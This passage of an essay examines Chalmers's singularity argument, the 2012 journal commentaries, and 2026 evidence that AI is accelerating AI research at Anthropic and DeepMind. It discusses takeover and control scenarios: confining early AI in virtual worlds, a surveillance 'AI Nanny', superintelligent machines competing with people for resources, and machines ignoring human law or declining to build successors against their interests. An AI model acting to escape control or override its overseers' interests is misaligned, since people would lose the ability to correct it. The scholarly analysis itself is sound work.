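The amplification premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, is Good's old argument. Chalmers defined a step as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its maker. If each machine can make another that is at least one step more intelligent than itself, the series will eventually reach superintelligence. Good had not explained why the steps should not shrink. Chalmers supplied the missing assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

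Chalmers saw that this was the crucial assumption and listed ways it might fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. Returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain and then a 2.5 per cent gain. Or greater intelligence may not make a system a better designer.

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with a comparison between people. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is fairly small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. Chalmers therefore thought that a gain of 10 per cent might well produce a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. The example is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that a small advantage can make one important invention possible, while the thesis is about repeated gains after the easier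 inventions have already been made. Turing also drew on the work of many other mathematicians, so the computer is a poor measure of what his own ability contributed.

Chalmers also noticed that whether the thesis holds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three machines in a row score 100, 110 and 121 on some test, each beats the last by 10 per cent, as the thesis requires. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so the percentage gain shrinks at every step and the thesis is false. Chalmers answered that the argument is of interest only for measures that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition is not much help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another.

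### An explosion without intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers worked out a version of the argument that doesn't use the word. It needs only two abilities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at making systems that have it. His example is programming ability. The second, H, is something people care about for its own sake, such as skill in some kind of reasoning, and it must rise when G rises far enough.

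He made this exact by defining G′ as the highest level of G that a system is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
- Whenever one system in the resulting line has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio.

Suppose that people have a programming ability of 100 and the best system they can build has 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as its makers, so the best system it can build must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best they can build, with an ability of at least 121. The same reasoning applies to that system and every system after it. In general, if the first ratio is δ, n generations multiply G by at least δⁿ.

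The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G high enough to guarantee it. Chalmers allowed a still weaker link, between G and the ability to create systems that have H. For instance, a brilliant but unhappy designer might be able to design happy machines.

This version is better because an advocate must say which ability is supposed to explode and why that matters. Chalmers mentioned doing science, making weapons, taking over the world and being happy, and noted that most such abilities do not amplify themselves. They will explode only if they are tied to something that does. But this version still assumes the proportionality thesis, now as the second condition on G, and the proof is short because that condition supplies nearly everything the proof needs.

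### How much the thesis has to bear

Chalmers noted that G need not amplify itself for ever. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, the process has to last only until δⁿ reaches 100. If each generation gains 10 per cent, this takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If reaching the desired level of H required a thousandfold increase in G, it would take 73 generations.

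If the gains halve each time, as in his example of diminishing returns, the result is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and so on. This product never gets past about 1.21. The whole chain, continued for ever, yields a machine 21 per cent better than the people who started it. There are many possibilities between these extremes:

| Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent every time | 100 times the start after 49 generations, with no limit |
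| 10 per cent at first, each gain 2 per cent smaller than the last | 100 times the start after 144 generations, levelling off near 130 times |
| 10 per cent at first, each gain 3 per cent smaller than the last | Levels off near 26 times the start |
| 10 per cent at first, each gain half the last | Levels off near 1.21 times the start |

The argument therefore holds only if any diminishing returns are mild. The chain eventually reaches a hundredfold gain if the improvements shrink by 2 per cent at each step, but never does if they shrink by 3 per cent, and no one in 2010 could tell which rate would apply.

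To add dates to this calculation, Chalmers turned to the argument on Yudkowsky's 1996 web page, in which ever-quicker doublings of computing speed all fit into four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985. Chalmers called this acceleration the speed explosion and pointed out that it is logically separate from an intelligence explosion, because machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. He then combined the two, supposing that every two years of work, as the machines experience time, produce a machine twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent.

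On those figures, if only intelligence improves, a hundredfold increase takes 98 years, or 49 generations of two years each. If speed also doubles each generation, but physics stops it after ten doublings, the first ten generations take just under four years. The machines then run 1,024 times as fast as people, so each of the other 39 generations takes about 17 hours, and together they take four weeks. The argument therefore needs a very large increase in speed, though not an infinite one, to justify "soon after". Chalmers acknowledged this when he added the premise that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than brains. He also had to assume that the work consists of thinking, because faster thinking would not shorten a month-long experiment.

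### What could stop it

Chalmers sorted the obstacles to a singularity into three groups. Structural obstacles, such as a ceiling on intelligence or diminishing returns, prevent any interesting ability from amplifying itself. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach a ceiling. He also considered the worry that a process of small improvements might get stuck because it could reach a better design only by passing through worse ones. He replied that designers can recognize a promising design that differs greatly from the current one and move straight to it.

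A correlation obstacle arises when some ability explodes but is only weakly correlated with anything people care about. Machines might become endlessly better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace. Chalmers called the strength of these correlations an open question, but suspected that enough of them would be strong enough to make an explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters in Chalmers's argument. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy, which halts most feedback loops in nature. Others involve motivation, since people might not want to build AI+ or might prevent others from building it, and AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to stop an explosion, though he considered it far from obvious that anything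 would.

One of his footnotes gives a reason to think that people would have the will to build AI+. He asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might block AI+ because of the danger, and they agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to get it first. So far, events have gone as they expected. In November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier while others called for a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

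### What the machines would value

Chalmers expected a superintelligence's values to largely determine what happens in a world that contains it. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he wrote, people could not expect to survive in the long run. He supported this with little more than the remark that people and machines may compete for space and energy, so his argument has the same gap as Yudkowsky's argument about atoms.

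Whether designers can influence those values depends partly on an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that reason does not determine what anyone should want, so a perfectly rational system could have any values. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

On Hume's view, becoming more intelligent does not in itself give a machine better values or a reason to abandon the ones it has. Designers therefore have to give the first machines good values and make sure that these survive every round of redesign. On Kant's view, a very intelligent machine might reject its designers' values as irrational. The designers would have less control, but they might also need less, because an intelligence explosion could bring a "morality explosion" with it. A developer who was confident of this would see little need to choose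 a machine's goals carefully.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and warned that the Kantian hope has several weak points. Intelligence may not go with rationality in Kant's sense, which perhaps already includes morality. Another problem is that, as he allowed earlier in the article, replacing people with more intelligent beings might be objectively good on some theories of value. A machine that was perfectly moral by one of those theories would not be safe for people. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom defended a claim close to Hume's, which he called the orthogonality thesis.

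Most of Chalmers's practical advice follows from the Humean view. He preferred AI that starts from human brains, by copying or enhancing them, because its faults would at least be familiar. Where that was impossible, designers could write values into a machine directly or reward it for the right actions as it learned. He noted that an AI told to fulfill people's values might do so by changing those values. He thought the mathematical proof of friendliness that Yudkowsky hoped for was an ideal that developers were unlikely to reach. Robin Hanson had argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answered that a much more powerful system would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

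He also suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first AI systems would be strongly averse to creating further systems, so that people had time to study each generation before allowing the next. He discussed confining early systems to virtual worlds for a similar reason. The leading companies have done nearly the opposite, using each generation of AI to help build the next.

### Thorstad's criticism

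The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of self-improving machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported. His reasons are that good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures, and that a process with many parts can improve only as fast as its slowest part allows. He finds that the leading philosophical defences, including Chalmers's, do not overcome these doubts.

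Thorstad is right that Chalmers gave too little support for a claim about dozens of successive generations. Apart from the comparison with Turing, Chalmers offered only a general sense that small gains in ability lead to breakthroughs. But Thorstad criticises a stronger claim than the one Chalmers made. Chalmers's conclusion allows decades for each of the later steps and does not require growth to continue for ever. As the 2 per cent case above shows, gains can shrink steadily and still add up to a very large increase. The two also disagree about the burden of proof. Chalmers claimed only that there was a case to answer, while Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary prediction needs strong evidence before anyone relies on it.

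Some researchers now expect superintelligence by a route that avoids the proportionality thesis. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published "From AGI to ASI", a paper co-written by Marcus Hutter, who had commented on Chalmers's draft. "From AGI to ASI" argues that superintelligence would emerge even if no single model ever got past the human level, so long as computing power kept growing, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report. A thousand copies of a human-level AI, increasing tenfold each year, would number a hundred million after five years, and they could share what they learned and think a hundred times faster than people. Chalmers had mentioned such a "population explosion" in a footnote, crediting Solomonoff. It might have most of the practical effects that concerned him, but it is less clear whether it would amount to AI++ in his sense, since a larger number of minds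 does not necessarily add up to a more intelligent one.

### Evidence from 2026

By late 2026 researchers could measure some of what Chalmers had to assume. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

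This is direct evidence that better AI helps people make better AI, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. The investigators observed no strong diminishing returns, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic cut their analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is the part that bears most directly on the proportionality thesis.

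An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, so a doubled pace is not enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concludes that the link from AI to labour is much stronger than he had thought. He takes the doubling to rule out the view that extra labour adds almost nothing to research effort without more computing power for experiments, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. He raised his estimate of the link from effort to better AI only a little, and thinks the question "could go either way".

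His breakdown shows how Chalmers's thesis could fail even when AI already helps research a great deal. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI supplies 20 per cent more labour, but this raises research effort by only 10 per cent, which makes the next AI 5 per cent better. If the same ratios hold in every round, each improvement is half the one before, as in the halving series, and AI approaches a limit of about 1.21 times its starting level.

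Google DeepMind's evidence from the same autumn is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that the laboratory's AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent gains and in the release of four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim this process runs by itself. Both statements can be true, because AI may do much of the work behind each new model while the overall rate of progress stays the same, if progress is also getting harder. The October finding deserves more weight than remarks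 in an interview because it comes from measurements, but it does not cover the later models.

There is also evidence about Chalmers's correlation obstacle. Anthropic's researchers came to produce eight times as much code, and METR (2026) examined what this could mean for their research. If code is useful only in combination with other work, coding must have become at least 23 times faster to produce that much, and researchers then spend their time on whatever else slows them down. If code can largely replace other work, a much smaller speed-up in coding would explain the same increase. Programming ability is clearly growing fast, but its growth does not measure how fast research is advancing.

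The gap is clearer on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google sees.

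### Chalmers's dates and the present

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He believed that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Just over half of the three decades have passed. METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time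 changed by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves were less certain.

The time horizon also has the problem with units that Chalmers foresaw. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal ratios on this scale therefore do not represent equal gains in ability, so a steady doubling time cannot by itself confirm or refute the proportionality thesis.

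Chalmers defines AI as a machine with at least the intelligence of an average human, judged by behaviour. The average human cannot program, so the models far exceed this standard on programming tasks. METR compares them with specialists on its judgement tasks, which is a higher standard than his. His estimate of when AI would arrive now looks too late, unless a machine must match an average person at everything to count.

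Current systems are above the human level in some abilities and below it in others, which fits Chalmers's account of G and H better than his progression from AI to AI+ to AI++. He had allowed that the loop might begin with a system well below human level overall, provided that it was good enough at improving systems. He did not think it obvious that such systems would exist, and he treated people creating AI+ as the clearest case. METR measured something between these two cases at Anthropic, where people and AI systems with uneven abilities improve the next model together.

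## The 26 commentaries of 2012 and Chalmers's reply

Plans for a symposium on Chalmers's article began before the article was in print. In 2010 he gave a plenary talk on the singularity at a consciousness conference in Tucson. At a closing party, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which Awret went on to guest-edit. Awret writes in his *Introduction* (2012) that he wanted replies from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists. He received so many pieces, some invited and some submitted, that they filled two issues.

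The target article came out in 2010. The journal printed thirteen commentaries in its first double issue of 2012 and the other thirteen, with Chalmers's reply, in another double issue later that year. The collection became a book in 2016, which can make the commentaries look more recent than they are.

Some contributors had already helped with the project. Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott and Carl Shulman had commented on Chalmers's draft, and Awret thanks Ben Goertzel for advice and Arkady Plotnitsky for discussions. The editing was light. Awret gets the writer Pamela McCorduck's first name wrong, and the editors printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a misunderstanding with him.

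Chalmers sorted the commentaries by their attitude to a singularity:

| Attitude | Number | Commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Think it likely | About 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Sympathetic | About 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
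| Wholly sceptical | About 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

Chalmers's numbers add up to 25 because he left out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. The editor invited many of the contributors and the rest chose to write, so the numbers are not a poll of expert opinion. Of the eight AI researchers, three thought a singularity likely and two were wholly sceptical. None of the nine academic philosophers was in the most favourable group.

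Two of the supporters made their own arguments. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, thought the abstract discussion unnecessary because his "Gödel machines", programs designed to rewrite themselves when they can prove the change is an improvement, were already well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that working versions lagged far behind the theory. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the universe must end in a collapse, and that only artificial intelligence could steer the collapse as the laws of physics require. Chalmers deferred to physicists on the physics, but pointed out that machines of human intelligence or less might be able to steer it.

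### Shrinking gains and the limits of computation

McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, attacked the step from AI+ to AI++. He observed that a series of exponentially shrinking improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require every machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed amount.

This answers the complaint about logic, but someone still has to show that real machines would go on gaining that much. Chalmers supported that claim with the proportionality thesis.

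McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed only a small extension, to get from AI to AI+. He expected more intelligent machines to invent new methods after that.

Chalmers argued that even if machines could not become much cleverer than people, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. It would also have to do without the project's factories, which took years to produce enough uranium and plutonium for a few bombs. The argument is more convincing for mathematics, where most of the work is thinking.

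Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a better one. Chalmers replied that a copied brain might work before anyone understood it, and that machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. Later developments have supported his reply, as companies now train very capable models without a full theory of either human thought or the models themselves.

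The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a device that follows step-by-step rules, and it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. It cannot solve some well-defined problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether that program will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that a machine with this level of computing power can never create one at a higher level, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. He also held that people are at the higher level, in which case AI could not even match them.

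Bringsjord's argument requires AI++ to be above the Turing level, and Chalmers saw no reason why it should be. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein. That level therefore includes enormous differences in intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of it. A machine could surpass every human scientist without solving any uncomputable problems. Chalmers added that if nature contains processes no Turing machine can imitate, an AI able to manipulate physical things might use them to build a machine above the Turing level, but his reply does not depend on this.

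### Bodies and surroundings

Other sceptics thought that intelligence is more than processing information. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, argued that a mind depends on its body and environment. Chalmers replied that his argument never equated intelligence with information-processing. He said that anyone who prefers "understanding" can substitute it for "intelligence" in every premise, and that if a machine needs a body and a society, engineers can supply or simulate them. Greenfield also stressed that neurons constantly adapt to new situations, which would make a brain very hard to copy. Chalmers thought that a simulation could include this adaptation, given centuries of development.

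These replies defend the possibility of AI better than they defend an intelligence explosion. A machine that learns by handling objects and dealing with people has to wait for them, however fast it thinks. A simulated world could run faster, but according to Awret, Heylighen held that an AI confined to one would be much less capable. Chalmers acknowledged that simulating the surroundings might take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but he did not discuss the loss of speed.

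Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubted that anyone could soon copy something as complex as the brain. In reply, Chalmers allowed one century to simulate cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are cautious, but because they allow 300 years for the first premise alone, readers could learn little from his argument about how urgently to prepare.

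### Growth and law

Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers had claimed too little. He expected a vast increase in intelligence within centuries simply because growth has sped up before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. By these estimates, farming sped up growth about 280-fold, and industry sped it up a further 60-fold. Another speedup of between 60-fold and 280-fold would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

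Hanson also mentioned the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers replied that this would add 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ at best and far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. He wrote that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up his view required. That is unfair, because the earlier accelerations are an argument, though two cases are weak evidence that another will follow. A better objection to Hanson is that he was describing what a whole civilisation can do, whereas Chalmers's conclusion is about individual systems.

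They also disagreed about what would protect people. Hanson saw the conflict between people and machines as another conflict between generations, which societies already manage with pensions, bequests and contracts. He thought people could pay machines to keep certain loyalties, and that the machines would hesitate to break these agreements for fear of undermining contracts they relied on themselves.

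Chalmers still doubted that much more powerful beings would respect human law, and added that people might not have enough to offer them. He mentioned the history of contact between indigenous and invading societies, which shows a weakness in Hanson's plan. Settlers often broke treaties with indigenous peoples while enforcing contracts among themselves, and machines could likewise keep a legal order that no longer covered people. To prevent this, people would need some influence over what the machines value, and Hanson had hoped to make that influence less important.

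### A guardian machine and a simulated world

Only three commentaries were mainly about how to handle a singularity: Hanson's, Roman Yampolskiy's study of confinement, and Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers that would prevent a singularity forever, or until people understood how to bring about a good one. He had already made the proposal in an essay on a futurist think tank's website, so this argument moved almost directly from the web into a journal.

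Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny was ready, another project would probably have a more intelligent machine that it could not control. A worldwide project with far greater resources might get ahead, but he doubted that governments could co-ordinate so well, and he thought a single breakaway group could defeat the plan.

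According to *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made a different objection, that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. The nanny would have to reinterpret its goals when people asked and give up control at a set time, and nobody could force a machine that policed the world to do either. Goertzel's plan would therefore work only if its builders solved most of the safety problem before anyone else solved the easier problem of building a powerful AI.

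A successful nanny would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz predicted a more violent one. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, in which advanced civilisations may run so many simulations of people that simulated people greatly outnumber the originals. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating the present world. He predicted that they would destroy this simulation before its inhabitants developed AI++ and became a threat.

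Chalmers had some sympathy for the simulation argument but not for Prinz's use of it. He thought superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations unobserved and collect the statistics at the end. Simulations that nobody watches would pose little danger to their makers. Neither philosopher had evidence about such beings' motives, so the exchange gives no reason to think a singularity more or less likely. Prinz also suggested that disease, weapons or environmental destruction might come before a singularity. Chalmers was content to conclude that there will be a singularity absent defeaters, which leaves open how likely the defeaters are.

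### What evolution shows about the difficulty of AI

Chalmers had argued in 2010 that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined whether evolution's success on one planet shows that intelligence is easy to produce.

Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and two theories about them are equally likely at first. The easy theory is that intelligence evolves on all 1,000, and the hard theory is that it evolves on only one. If a probe landed on a planet picked at random and found intelligent life, the easy theory would become 1,000 times as likely as the hard one. But the Earth was not picked at random, because under either theory everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

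Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom compared the two leading rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers who exist. On both theories, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so the finding leaves the odds even. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. If every planet with intelligence has the same population, the easy theory has 1,000 times as many observers as the other and becomes 1,000 times as likely, just as if a probe had found intelligence on a random planet.

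The self-indication assumption therefore rescues Chalmers's argument, but it has strange consequences. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the hard theory implies that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this theory is false, even if all the other evidence makes it a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy theory. They should also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave this idea any chance of being true.

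Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would also count under the self-sampling assumption, and found some in other animals. The existence of observers guarantees intelligence on only one line of descent, so clever animals on other lines count as evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and can use tools. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

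Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from worms to animals as clever as crows, but this doesn't settle how hard the other steps to human intelligence were. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from an octopus or a crow to human-level intelligence may be hard, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was easy to extend.

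The timing of human evolution also provides evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom used, the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so human intelligence arrived 80 per cent of the way through. Among similar planets where intelligence evolves, the proportion on which it arrives at least that early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three hard steps, 21 per cent for seven and about 1 per cent for twenty, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely.

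This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard they were, so one step could still have been astronomically improbable. But if that step was, say, the origin of life, AI researchers don't have to repeat it. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone could soon create AI by rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, a rate that would make them about 10¹⁵ times as powerful in a century.

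The lower estimate appears to contain a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10²⁵ neurons running a billion times faster than in life, and their least demanding model of a neuron needs about one operation per second. Multiplying these figures gives 10³⁴, a thousand times their lower estimate. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, but a careful referee might have caught it. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, though Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

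Chalmers had little to add and was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption. But in his clearest concession in the reply, he decided to give his evolutionary argument only a secondary role, behind the argument from copying brains.

### Whether anyone would notice an explosion

Hutter wrote that he agreed with essentially everything in Chalmers's article but thought it left unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world running on ever more computing power, and considered what people outside it and minds inside it would experience.

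If the computers improve without using more matter, people outside can at first record what happens and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually they may see only noise, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. If the computers instead turn more and more matter into hardware, people outside have to compete with them for resources and will probably lose. People outside do not see intelligence rise without limit in either case.

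The minds inside may notice even less. If extra computing power speeds up them and their virtual surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power is used to run more minds at the old speed, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might. Hutter concluded that computing speed could explode without anyone experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

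Chalmers expected both groups to notice more than this. He thought an explosion would probably have effects outside the computers, even if only a brief period of contact or "sudden death". Minds inside would probably have something that had not sped up to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how fast they did it. He is right that a perfectly uniform increase in speed is a special case, and Hutter called his own scenarios caricatures.

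Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and devised a measure that gives every agent a score between zero and one. AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but machines might get closer and closer to it.

Hutter used chess to show how much measured progress depends on the scale. If perfect play scores 1 and programs improve steadily towards it, a program's score I can be converted with the formula 1/(1 − I), which turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. On the new scale, the programs' ability grows without limit, although their play has almost stopped improving. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for chess, but added that among rivals close to the limit, a tiny advantage might decide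 which of them survived. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty with units in his proportionality thesis.

Chalmers defined a singularity as an intelligence explosion and counted Hutter among the four commentators who thought one likely. But Hutter wrote only that this century "may" see a technological explosion, which would not necessarily include an intelligence explosion. By that definition, Chalmers had perhaps three wholehearted supporters.

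### The premise that few examined

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it. Several came close. McDermott's shrinking series is what would happen if the thesis failed, and Hutter discussed a ceiling on intelligence. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that as intelligence increases, the ability to design may improve by less and less. But Chalmers answered Aleksander on other points and mostly referred McDermott back to the definitions and arguments in the original article, so he did little to test the thesis in his reply either.

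The best challenge to Good's argument came from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, who remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people. Chalmers worked this into a parody of the argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

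Hardly anyone would believe this conclusion, and Chalmers suggested where the argument goes wrong. People may not know how to train a superteacher. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. A defender of Good can answer that engineers can give a machine a bigger brain, while teachers have to work with their pupils' existing brains. This difference is real, but it is a fact about computers that Good's argument does not include. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, his argument needs evidence about how design ability grows, and the commentaries contained very little.

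The journal's subject helps to explain this. In the first issue of commentaries, the philosopher Barry Dainton had 44 pages for a piece on simulated worlds and personal identity, while McDermott, the only sceptic in that issue who discussed Chalmers's premises in detail, had six. Chalmers gave about two-fifths of his reply to consciousness, personal identity and uploading (transferring a mind to a computer). The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote mainly about his old disagreement with Chalmers over consciousness and offered seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's view. Dennett's one concrete objection to the singularity was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about.

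Dennett and McDermott also thought other problems deserved more attention, such as dependence on the internet, or an environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

Chalmers judged that his numbered premises had partly served their purpose, because three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with them in detail. He also concluded that most of the arguments against a singularity had "straightforward replies", but his reply came last in the journal, so the commentators could not dispute that there.

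Chalmers and Dennett returned to the subject seven years later at a public event in Brooklyn. Brockman (2019) reports in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* that more than 1,200 people attended. No philosophy journal published a detailed criticism of the growth assumptions behind Chalmers's argument until 2024, when Thorstad's appeared in *Philosophical Studies*.

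## Bostrom's 2012 paper on the goals of superintelligent machines

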